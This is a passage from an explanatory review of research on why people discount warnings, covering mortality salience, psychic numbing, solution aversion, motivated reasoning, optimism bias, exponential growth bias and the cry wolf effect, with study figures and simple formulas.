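The wider literature is harder to judge. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, pooled 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their mind. The average effect was *g* = 0.34, but various corrections for selective publication lowered it to between −0.36 and 0.15. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, reviewed at least 643 studies of reminders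 of death and found that their statistical methods often gave conflicting results. They concluded that some of the studies had probably detected a real effect, but most were too small and many of the results may be spurious. They advised future researchers to expect a correlation of 0.18, about half the earlier average. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is harsher, and suggests that this review may be the end of terror management theory.

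Evidence also conflicts with how supporters of the theory explain the delay. They say that people first suppress thoughts of death, which then return. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested this with 3,447 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. The students wrote about death or dental pain, then did tasks such as completing the word fragment "COFF _ _", which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Writing about death did bring death-related words to mind, but most strongly straight away. Students who read an article about a hotel before completing the fragments produced about 0.2 fewer such words, out of a possible six, than those who completed them immediately. Reminders of death therefore do make people think about death, at least briefly, but it is doubtful whether thinking about death leads them to defend a worldview.

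### Warnings about the climate and extinction

Few experiments have tested whether thoughts of death make people reject a warning. *The impact of death priming on climate change denial* (Gerber and Anaki, 2024) did so with 219 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants answered true-or-false questions about either dying or pain, which gave them no evidence about the climate. They then completed a climate denial scale from 1 to 6, either immediately or after a five-minute word puzzle.

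Denial was lower immediately after the questions about death than after the questions about pain (3.37 against 3.69). If thinking about death simply made people shut out bad news, one would expect denial to be higher. Gerber and Anaki had predicted the drop, reasoning that people who are consciously thinking about death pay attention to dangers.

Gerber and Anaki also predicted that denial would rise among Republicans after the delay. The overall test was not significant (*p* = 0.359). They did find a rise when they analysed Republicans separately and adjusted for political activity, but that comparison involved only 49 people. Participants reported their political activity after the questions about death, which may have influenced their answers. Gerber and Anaki called this finding preliminary.

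*Environmental threat in France* (Labarre and Felonneau, 2022) reports two experiments that used a threat to people's way of life rather than to their lives. Students watched a short film of landscapes with no text, a text about gravity or a text about climate change. In the first experiment, with 148 students, the climate text explained that France would have to change its whole system. Average denial was 2.17 after this text, 2.20 with no text and 2.48 after the gravity text. In the second, with 144 students, the climate text said that they would soon have to change their own habits. Average denial was 2.71 after this text, 2.05 with no text and 2.50 after the gravity text. The second result looks more like a defensive reaction, but the gravity text seems to have raised denial almost as much, and the main analysis found no significant effect in either experiment. The researchers had not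 checked whether students found the films threatening, and most of the students leaned left, so the films may not have challenged their worldview.

It is unclear what the theory predicts about extinction. Patriotism can offer symbolic immortality only if the nation survives, and human extinction would end every nation. In *Apocalypse Now*, Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025) combined reminders of death with an apocalyptic, a destructive or a neutral video. People who had both the reminder and the apocalyptic video thought about death the most, but they defended their worldview less. The paper suggests that extinction makes symbolic immortality seem pointless. If so, warnings of extinction should not make people cling to their worldview the way ordinary reminders of death supposedly do.

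Treger and colleagues had 47 people write about the sudden end of all human life, and found no difference between their ratings and those of people who wrote about dental pain or losing their friends. In one analysis that adjusted for age, the people who wrote about the end of human life judged the anti-American essay more harshly than those who wrote about their own death. That fits the original prediction better than it fits the result of Rihs and colleagues, but it was one statistically significant finding in a model that explained about 3% of the variation.

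In two studies reported in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues found that firm believers in an immortal soul were less resistant than non-believers to an article predicting the end of humanity. The theory can explain this, since believers expect to live on even if humanity doesn't. But many religions teach that the world will end, so believers may have found the article more plausible. In three further studies, thoughts of symbolic immortality made believers more resistant to such predictions, which is harder to explain by religious teaching alone.

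### Psychic numbing

In 1962, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, and he described the results in *Death in Life* (1968). Many survivors remembered walking among the dead and dying, fully aware of what was happening but feeling nothing. Lifton thought this loss of feeling had protected them from being overwhelmed, and he called it psychic numbing when it lasted. He later applied the term to people who live under the threat of nuclear war without apparent distress. This is a much bigger claim, because the survivors had stopped reacting to horrors they had seen, whereas someone who has only read about nuclear weapons may never have had strong feelings to suppress.

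The psychologist Paul Slovic took up the term for the way feelings respond to numbers. People notice the difference between one candle and two more easily than the difference between 100 and 101, and Slovic proposed that something similar happens with lives. A simple way to write this is

$$F(N) = N^{a}, \quad 0 < a < 1$$

where $F$ is the strength of feeling about $N$ deaths. If $a$ is 0.5, a disaster that kills a million people feels only ten times as bad as one that kills 10,000. Slovic also argued that the reality can be worse than this curve, with total feeling falling as the number of victims rises.

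The best-known experiment is in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic. Participants had earned $5 and could give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Adding the statistics seemed to reduce sympathy for Rokia. But Rokia had a name and a photograph, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of victims from that of a vivid story.

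The finding has not held up well. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the experiment with 1,004 people and found no difference between the girl and the statistics.

People may feel little about large numbers because their imagination is limited, or because they are defending themselves against the feeling. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, separated these explanations by changing people's motives. Participants read about either one child or eight children in need, and some expected to be asked for money afterwards. Only those who expected the request felt less compassion for the eight than for the one. The request doesn't change how badly the children are suffering, so this looks like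 a defence against a feeling that could lead people to give money. The result also suggests that people can feel for a group when they don't expect it to cost them money. Given how the Rokia experiment fared, this finding needs a large replication before anyone relies on it.

Extinction may also fail to stand out because people are counting immediate deaths, which has little to do with numbness. Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) describes studies in which people compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most of humanity, and extinction. Most thought the step from no catastrophe to the first disaster was worse than the step from there to extinction. That is sensible if they were counting immediate deaths, since most of those occur in the first disaster. When the researchers changed the wording slightly to draw attention to the long-term future,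 more people judged extinction to be the greater loss. Apparently, people had been answering a different question from the one philosophers had in mind.

### Nuclear war: denial or helplessness?

Susan Fiske's *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987) reviewed research on what ordinary Americans thought about nuclear war. Most considered it fairly unlikely but expected to die if it happened. They seldom worried about it, and although most supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, very few did anything to bring one about. This inaction could have been what Cohen called implicatory denial. It was not literal denial, since people accepted that the weapons existed and would probably kill them in a war.

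About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams et al., 1986) compared opinion polls taken before and after the broadcast and found hardly any change. This may reflect numbing, but most viewers already believed that a nuclear war would be catastrophic, so the film gave them little reason to change their minds. It also offered them nothing to do about the danger, so in Witte's terms it combined high threat with low efficacy.

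People know much less about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cause crops to fail around the world. In January 2023, Paul Ingram of the University of Cambridge surveyed 3,000 people, half in the United Kingdom and half in the United States, for *Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control*. Only 3.2% of the British and 7.5% of the Americans had heard of nuclear winter through recent media or culture. Ingram also asked how their governments should respond if Russia used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Among people who had first seen graphics about nuclear winter, support for nuclear retaliation was 13% lower in the United Kingdom and 16% lower in the United States. People determined not to think about nuclear war would probably have ignored the graphics, so ignorance seems to explain some of the public's silence about nuclear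 winter. But answering a survey takes little effort, and the graphics may not have made these respondents any more likely to act.

Helplessness explains the inaction described in Fiske's review at least as well as denial does. Fiske noted that anti-nuclear activists believed more strongly than other people that citizens could influence policy. Someone without that belief could be fully aware of the danger and still see no point in attending a meeting. They might be right, since one person's chance of changing nuclear policy is tiny. But the difference between activists and other people doesn't settle which explanation is correct, because taking part in a campaign may make people feel more effective, and "nothing can be done" can be an excuse.

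Recent research on people who expect the world to end is consistent with this. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) reports that about a third of respondents in one set of surveys thought it would happen in their lifetime. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* reports that those who thought humans were causing the end supported more extreme measures to prevent global disasters, while those who thought it was in God's hands were less likely to support prevention. Both groups believed the end was coming, but they disagreed about whether people could stop it.

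## Rejecting a danger because of its remedy or one's political group

People who believe that humanity could stop a danger may still dislike what stopping it would take. A carbon tax costs money, and to many conservatives it also means a bigger government. People who accept a warning can also lose the respect of friends who think the danger is a hoax, or lose confidence that their country is well run. Psychologists have proposed each of these drawbacks as a motive for doubting dangers, mainly to explain why American conservatives are more sceptical about climate change than liberals are.

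### Disliking the remedy

In 2014 Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay introduced the term solution aversion for doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes their three experiments. In the one about climate change, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, and others evaluated a free-market approach such as innovative green technology.

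Participants all read the same temperature forecast, but the proposed remedy varied. Among Republicans, 55% of those who read about a free-market remedy believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as forecast, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs. Some Republicans therefore seem to have rejected the forecast because they disliked regulation.

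Liberals reacted similarly to a remedy they disliked. In an experiment on violent break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws than when it was tighter ones.

Republicans' expectations about how well each remedy would work probably don't explain why they forecast more warming after reading about markets. A remedy that works would keep temperatures down, and Republicans presumably expect more from markets than from regulation, so these expectations should have led them to forecast less warming. It is harder to rule out that the tax made some Republicans distrust the whole text.

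The samples were also small, with 120 to 188 people in each experiment, which probably leaves a few dozen Republicans for each remedy. With 25 in each group, for example, the 33-point gap would have a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 58 points. Campbell and Kay said larger samples would give clearer results.

*Not My Pandemic* applied the idea to COVID-19 in an experiment with 438 Americans in September 2020. Participants watched a one-minute video that presented either strict government policies or market competition as the way to handle the virus. Both versions ended with the same expert projections that 280,000 Americans would have died by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines, and 480,000 if they did not. Participants then gave their own estimates for each case.

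After the video about markets, conservatives gave higher estimates only for the case in which people followed the guidelines, and strong supporters of free markets did so only for the case in which people ignored them. Two of the four comparisons matched the theory's prediction, so the replication was patchy. Other researchers have found the effect for climate change. In a study that Graham Dixon of Ohio State University discussed with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, conservatives became more accepting of climate change when the researchers highlighted free-market remedies.

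Surveys that only compare people are much weaker evidence, because people's view of a danger could shape their view of the remedy, rather than the reverse. In *Motivated disbelief in immigration policy*, conservatives who gave little support to a policy also thought that undocumented workers suffered less wage theft. But anyone who thinks wage theft is rare has an ordinary reason to see little need for a policy. The same problem affects pandemic research described by Heterodox Academy, which measured how threatening people found COVID-19, what they wanted the government to do about it, and how much it had affected them. Differences in experience explained little of the gap between liberals and conservatives. Political wishes could explain it instead, but a person who honestly thinks a virus is mild will also oppose strict rules.

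### Staying in line with one's group

Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion comes from a person's own ideology, not from belonging to a group. A better-known explanation, identity-protective cognition, is that people judge evidence in ways that keep them in line with their group's views. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, its main proponent, argued that this can be sensible for the individual, because one person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but holding an opinion their group rejects can lose them friends or customers.

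If people use their intelligence to protect their standing, the most capable people should disagree the most. Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this with about 1,500 American adults in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012). On average, people who knew more science and were better with numbers were very slightly less worried about the climate, though they should have been more worried if ignorance caused scepticism. The pattern also differed with people's values. Greater knowledge went with somewhat more worry among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, but with less worry among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism.

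These are correlations, and people who know more science differ from others in many ways, including how much they have already read about the climate. Kahan and colleagues therefore designed a task with a right answer for *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Some participants saw results from an invented skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
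| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

They had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not use it. It is tempting to compare 223 with 107, or 223 with 75, and conclude that the cream works. But far more people used the cream than went without it, so the right comparison is between the shares who got better:

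$$\frac{223}{223+75} \approx 75\% \qquad\qquad \frac{107}{107+21} \approx 84\%$$

A smaller share of the cream users recovered, so the trial suggests that the cream does harm.

Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows now showed cities with and without the ban, and the columns showed cities where crime had fallen or risen. With "crime fell" above the first column, the numbers implied that the ban had made crime worse. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the same numbers implied that the ban had reduced crime.

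In the gun version, participants did better when the right answer suited their politics. The advantage was about 45 percentage points among people who were good with numbers and about 25 among those who were less so. Kahan and colleagues' explanation was that the problem has a tempting wrong answer, which people of any ability accept if it suits their politics. When it conflicts with their politics, they look for a mistake, but only those good with numbers find it.

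Prior beliefs could produce the same pattern without group loyalty, because anyone has some reason to recheck a table that contradicts what they already think.

Larger tests have not supported the claim that numeracy increases the bias. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) did not confirm it, and neither did *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). The wider literature is divided. Hutmacher and colleagues cite six studies that suggest numerate people judge evidence more in line with their attitudes, two that found no clear effect and two that found the opposite.

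Their own British experiments on emissions rules help to explain the confusion, because the researchers scored simple misreading of the figures separately from political bias, the tendency to give answers that fit one's own attitude. Numerate people misread the figures less but were about as biased as everyone else.

### Defending the existing order

System justification is the tendency to see the existing social and political order as fair and worth protecting. Researchers measure it by asking whether people agree with statements such as "Most policies serve the greater good" (Association for Psychological Science, *The Mind of the Climate Change Skeptic*). *System Justification, the Denial of Global Warming* (Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith, 2010) found that people who scored high on this measure were more likely to deny environmental problems. The proposed reason is that admitting an environmental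 disaster would mean admitting that the system had caused it. But someone who thinks the government generally works well might also reason that it would already have dealt with a serious danger.

Feygina and colleagues then tried to remove the motive. They had 41 students read a text about how much their well-being depended on their country. Some also read that protecting the environment was patriotic and would preserve the American way of life. The strongest defenders of the system tended to be less willing than the other students to help the environment, but not if they had read this addition.

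Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, repeated the experiment with 567 American adults. The patriotic message did not change the relationship between system justification and people's intentions to help the environment, but it did change the relationship between system justification and signing petitions. With the message, the share of people who signed most of the petitions rose from 34% to 49% among those high in system justification and fell from 61% to 47% among those low in it. When the researchers counted the exact number of petitions instead of sorting people into three groups, they found a clear benefit only among people with extremely high system justification scores, who are rare.

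Kim and colleagues also added a group that read nothing. In that group, defenders of the system did intend to do less for the environment, so the original correlation seems sound even though the remedy for it is not. Vlasceanu and colleagues included a similar message among the eleven interventions in their 63-country study. It raised belief in climate change by less than one percentage point and did not increase tree planting. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis by Sotola and Credé, who estimated that only 14% of the main effects in experiments on system justification would replicate.

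### Looking for motivated denial directly

A motive can exist without changing what people believe. In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tested whether people play down climate change to excuse their own selfishness. Their survey of 4,000 American adults was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they collected the data and could not reject the paper for a disappointing result.

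About 1,600 people took part in the test of beliefs. Half could keep $20 or let it go to a climate charity. The other half could only divide the $20 between two climate charities. Everyone then guessed how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, and could earn up to $4 for accuracy. Someone who has just kept money that could have gone to a climate charity would feel better if the science were uncertain, but the $20 does not affect what scientists think.

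In the first group, 41% kept the money. If people in that group had used doubt as an excuse, they should have guessed a higher number of doubtful scientists than the other group did. They guessed 33 on average, compared with 36 in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.3 to 0.8, so any increase in doubt from the temptation was probably less than one scientist in 100.

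In a second test, another 1,600 people chose between a video that followed the science and one that disputed it. About half chose the one that disputed it, whether or not they had been able to keep the money. In a third test, people knew about the videos before they decided what to do with the $20, so they could plan to keep it and then watch a video that excused their choice. They were not significantly more likely to keep the money.

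This is the strongest evidence against motivated climate denial, because the researchers assigned the motive at random and the sample was large. But the motive was weak. Only one participant in ten had a decision carried out, and the computer chose at random between the $20 decision and the guess, so keeping the money was worth about $1 on average, far less than a coal miner has at stake. The reward for accuracy may also have kept some people from fooling themselves.

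Stoetzer and Zimmermann also noted that resisting the temptation might have strengthened some people's belief in climate change, hiding defensive doubt in others. They found some sign of this, but only in an unplanned analysis. More importantly, they tested self-interest rather than group loyalty, and they suggested that group identity might be the stronger force. Loyalty is much harder to test because researchers cannot randomly assign people to a political party.

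### Party or prior belief?

Druckman and McGrath pointed out that people who want the truth can still reach different conclusions if they trust different sources. If these people also vote for different parties, a researcher who records their votes but not which sources they trust will see a partisan split, even though none of them considered politics.

Kahan, too, separated the influence of a group from that of prior belief. In identity-protective cognition, people give evidence more weight because it fits their group's position, while in confirmation bias they do so because it fits what they already believe. Confirmation bias can even be rational, because a person who is unsure how reliable a source is should trust it less when it contradicts a lot of other information. Party and prior belief are usually correlated, so most studies could not separate their effects.

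However, party and belief in climate change do not always go together. *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) found only moderate correlations between the two (0.34 and 0.44 in two samples), and most Republicans in both samples accepted that humans contribute to climate change. The researchers used these Republicans, and the Democrats who doubted climate change, to separate the two explanations.

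Participants rated how much they agreed with six arguments, three for human-caused climate change and three against. None of the arguments mentioned parties or policies. Some participants, chosen at random, had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little capacity for careful thought. The others could take their time. The competing accounts differ on how extra thought should change people's reactions to the sceptical arguments.

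| What careful thought is for | Prediction for the sceptical arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting one's party identity | Republicans agree more and Democrats agree less, whatever they believed before | Not found |
| Getting closer to the scientific view | Everyone agrees less | Not found |
| Making judgements fit existing beliefs | People who doubt climate change agree more and believers agree less, whatever their party | Found in both experiments |

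The result is clearest among Republicans. When given time to think, those who doubted climate change agreed more with the sceptical arguments, while those who accepted it agreed less. If people used reasoning to defend their party's position, both groups should have moved in the same direction.

Extra thought made no significant difference to people's reactions to the arguments *for* climate change. Bago and colleagues suspected that people had already heard these arguments and made up their minds about them. A further experiment with 4,733 people supported this. The sceptical arguments were less familiar, and extra thought had its largest effect on reactions to the least familiar arguments. The researchers count this as indirect evidence that people were not defending cherished beliefs, because people should hold stronger beliefs about familiar arguments. That inference is weaker, since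 a defensive reader would also need more thought to deal with an unfamiliar argument.

The experiments do not rule out an effect of party loyalty. Republicans still rated the arguments somewhat differently from Democrats with the same beliefs, whether or not they had time to think. Loyalty may also have shaped those beliefs years earlier, for instance by determining which news channel people watched. If so, adjusting for prior belief removes part of loyalty's effect. The results fit people who are honestly seeking the truth, but they also fit people who are rationalising beliefs that have nothing to do with party. Bago and colleagues favour the first explanation because it is simpler, but they say their data do not settle the question.

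Distrust of sources can also be mistaken for dislike of a remedy or loyalty to a party. During the pandemic, American conservatives took fewer precautions than liberals. But according to UCLA Health's *Conservatives' sensitivity to pandemic threat suppressed by distrust of science, media*, conservatives who trusted scientists and the media took more precautions than progressives did. An aversion to government rules would presumably have held these conservatives back too, so much of the gap seems to have come from whom people believed. However, people may also adjust whom they trust to suit their politics.

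Experiments that change the messenger cannot resolve this either. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change under the name of Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. The appeal could be more effective when it came from Republican or military leaders. A Republican who responds to a Republican leader may be following the group, or may think that someone with no political reason to exaggerate is more likely to be right. The $20 experiment avoids this problem, as does Bago and colleagues' approach of studying people whose party and beliefs conflict.

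### How much survives testing

Dislike of the remedy has the best support of the political motives, because researchers randomly assigned the remedy people read about. The true size of the effect is unknown. Large effects in small samples tend to shrink when other researchers repeat the work, and the mixed results from the pandemic suggest that this one has shrunk too. The effect also seems to require an audience that already objects to the remedy. Democrats believed in the warming whichever remedy they read about, and liberals' death estimates did not depend on which video they saw.

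Studies in several countries and on several subjects have found that people tend to read figures in line with their attitudes, but the evidence that people skilled with numbers do this more is weak. Communicators therefore have less reason to fear that teaching people to understand the evidence will deepen the split. Bago and colleagues conclude that accurate information may work in the long run by changing the beliefs people use to judge new arguments, though they found that merely asking doubters to think harder can make them more doubtful.

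Political differences in belief are also smaller outside the United States than American research might suggest. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* analysed the answers of 51,224 people in 60 countries. Liberals believed in climate change more than conservatives did, but the difference was fairly small (*d* = 0.29). The effects of the eleven interventions on belief did not detectably differ between the two groups. If conservatives were determined to reject the danger, their beliefs should have changed less than those of liberals, but the interventions changed everyone's beliefs so little that a modest difference would have been hard to see.

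## Optimism, exponential growth and false alarms

People can underestimate a danger without wanting to. They may misjudge their own risk or how fast the danger grows, or they may have heard too many false alarms. These errors can look like defences, but they call for a different response.

### Unrealistic optimism

For *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On average, the students thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events less likely. Any one student might have been right, but students cannot, on average, have better chances than the average student. Psychologists call this pattern unrealistic optimism.

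Weinstein's method is direct, since each student made the comparison in a single answer. The indirect method uses two questions. In surveys described in *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?*, Europeans estimated their own risk of catching the virus in the coming weeks, and then how many out of 100 people in their country were at risk. Someone who answered 5% to the first question and 20 to the second would count as optimistic.

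If people lower their estimates because the danger is unpleasant to think about, unrealistic optimism is a defence. But Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note*, showed that unbiased answers can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 5 people in every 100 will get a disease, and that everyone knows whether they will be one of them. The average risk is 5%, so 95 people are slightly below average and five are far above it. On a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 means average risk, the 95 might choose −1 and the five would choose +3. The group's average is then

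$$\frac{95 \times (-1) + 5 \times 3}{100} = -0.8$$

A researcher would read this as optimism, even though nobody has made a mistake. The scale is too short for the five to show how much worse their chances are. Small samples add to the problem because they can miss people with worse chances altogether. More than a third of random samples of 20 people would include none of them.

Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) then ran five studies that controlled for these statistical problems and found no evidence of remaining optimism (*Unrealistic comparative optimism*).

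Another explanation is that people think mostly about their own chances and forget to consider everyone else's. They rate their risk of a rare misfortune as below average because it seems unlikely to happen to them, even though it is just as unlikely to happen to other people. If so, people should be too pessimistic about common misfortunes. *Egocentrism and focalism in unrealistic optimism (and pessimism)* (Kruger and Burrus, 2004) found this pessimism, which wishful thinking would not explain.

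Surveys from early in the COVID-19 pandemic may make people look more optimistic than they were. According to *Does the Coronavirus Epidemic Take Advantage of Human Optimism Bias?*, most people surveyed in France, Italy, the United Kingdom and Switzerland in February 2020 put their risk of infection at around 1%. Epidemiologists had already warned that 40–70% of the world's population could catch the virus within the year. But if the surveys asked about the coming weeks rather than the whole year, 1% may not have been a foolish answer.

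People sometimes rated their own risk below other people's and sometimes above it. *Beliefs and Risk Perceptions About COVID-19* describes two representative surveys during the first French lockdown. People put their own risk about 11 points below the share of the population they expected to catch the virus in the first survey, and about 12 points above it in the second. A lasting need to feel safe would not easily explain this reversal.

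In another study, *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse*, participants rated their own likelihood of infection at 33 on average and their peers' at 42, but gave almost the same risk of dying if infected (11.3 for themselves and 11.4 for their peers). If they had been protecting themselves from a frightening thought, we would expect a larger gap for death than for infection. People who stay at home more than their friends have good reason to expect a lower risk of infection, but they have little control over whether they would survive it. However, *Comparative optimism about infection and recovery from COVID-19*, a survey of 645 British adults, found that people thought they were less likely than others to need hospital or intensive care. It recruited participants through social media, so they may not have been typical.

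People often rate their own risk as lower than other people's, but this is poor evidence that they are defending themselves against a warning.

### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If an outbreak starts with $N_0$ cases and doubles every $d$ days, the number of cases after $t$ days is

$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

In March 2020, confirmed coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. The table starts with 1,000 cases. It compares doubling every three days with the forecast of someone who sees 1,000 new cases in the first three days and expects the same increase every three days after that.

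| Day | Cases double every three days | 1,000 new cases every three days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 32,000 | 6,000 |
| 30 | 1,024,000 | 11,000 |

The columns are identical for the first three days, but after a month the left-hand figure is more than 90 times the right-hand one. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to expect growth like that in the right-hand column when the left-hand one is correct. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* includes a classic puzzle about algae that double every day and cover a pond after 60 days. They cover half of it only on day 59. On day 50 they cover about a thousandth of the pond, and anyone who warned then that they would soon cover all of it would probably sound hysterical.

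*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average.

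Conservatives made this error more than liberals did, but a political motive to play down the virus doesn't seem to explain the difference. Conservatives gave higher figures than liberals for the first three days, whereas someone who wanted the outbreak to seem small would presumably give low figures throughout. Lammers and colleagues suggest that conservatives had followed President Trump's incorrect remarks, which would make the difference partly a matter of whom people trusted.

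In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses showed the exponential pattern more clearly, and they supported social distancing more than the other half did.

These participants had learned both a new fact about the virus and a way to avoid a mistake. The third study separated the two. Everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days later. Some answered immediately, while others first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. The second group gave final estimates that were 173% higher and was more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. Both groups had the same information about the virus, so the step-by-step calculation caused the difference.

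The effects on support for distancing were statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (*p* = 0.019 and 0.024). *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* reports a similar result from Germany, where educational prompts reduced the bias and increased consent to distancing measures. But people can support precautions without understanding exponential growth. Among the German students in *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, 39% strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example of exponential growth, yet most of the students clearly favoured distancing.

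Some of the opposition to distancing therefore came from a mistake in arithmetic, and a short explanation reduced that opposition. People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that exponential growth will continue indefinitely. Every outbreak eventually stops doubling because it runs out of people to infect or people change their behaviour, so someone who doubts that a trend will continue may understand it well.

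### The cry wolf effect

The cry wolf effect is the tendency to respond less to a warning after earlier false alarms. It is named after Aesop's fable, in which a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms about a wolf that nobody comes when a real one appears. A resident of Carnation, a town whose emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, told Nautilus that she and others were experiencing the effect.

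Researchers have studied the effect most closely with tornadoes in the United States, where forecasters keep a record of every warning. They use the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no event follows:

$$\text{false alarm ratio} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms} + \text{correct warnings}}$$

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* to look for a cry wolf effect in casualties from 1986 to 2004. Allowing for other differences, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings, so the link to behaviour is an inference.

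In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning about how they had responded. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken shelter or any other precaution. They estimated that the odds of acting were about 18% lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher.

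People seemed not to know how often their local warnings were false. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent), 65% chose 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. People's ratings were not predicted by the true ratio and did not predict what they did. People may learn from false alarms without being able to report what they have learned, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects sheltering. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their result, and noted that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no cry wolf effect.

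*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) also found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the American Southeast. The actual share of local warnings that were false did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. Participants guessed on average that 39% of warnings were false, and those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. After a false alarm, people reported much more relief and gratitude than during the warning, and no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, although 38% said they would second-guess them.

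What people say they would do is weak evidence of what they actually do. The surveys were also poorly suited to detecting an effect of the true false-alarm ratio, because nearly a third of the participants lived in counties where every recorded warning had been a false alarm, which left less variation to study.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an experiment, which avoids the problem of differences between places. In it, 2,000 UK residents played a game with ten seasons, any of which could bring extreme weather and wipe out their points. Before each season, they saw a forecast and said how many of their 500 points they would spend on protection. For the first nine seasons, some received accurate forecasts and others received forecasts that often exaggerated the risk. By design, about 28%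 of warnings were false alarms in the first group and 57% in the second.

In the last season, when everyone's forecasts were accurate, people who received a warning offered 330 points in the first group and 305 in the second (*d* = −0.20). False alarms from the early seasons reduced offers about as much as recent ones. The cry wolf effect was therefore small but lasting. It seems reasonable, since the second group's forecasts had overstated the danger. People still offered more when the forecast gave a higher probability, and that probability affected their offers more than the false alarms did.

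The experiment provides the clearest evidence that false alarms themselves cause the effect, but it used a game with small payments, which is very different from a tornado. The tornado studies leave the size of the effect in real emergencies uncertain.

### Why good warnings are often false alarms

A warning can be worth acting on even when the danger will probably not arrive, so a high false alarm ratio doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters are doing a bad job.

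Suppose that boarding up a house before a storm costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$. If the storm has a probability $p$ of striking, doing nothing leads to an average loss of $pL$. Boarding up is worthwhile if it costs less than that:

$$C < pL, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

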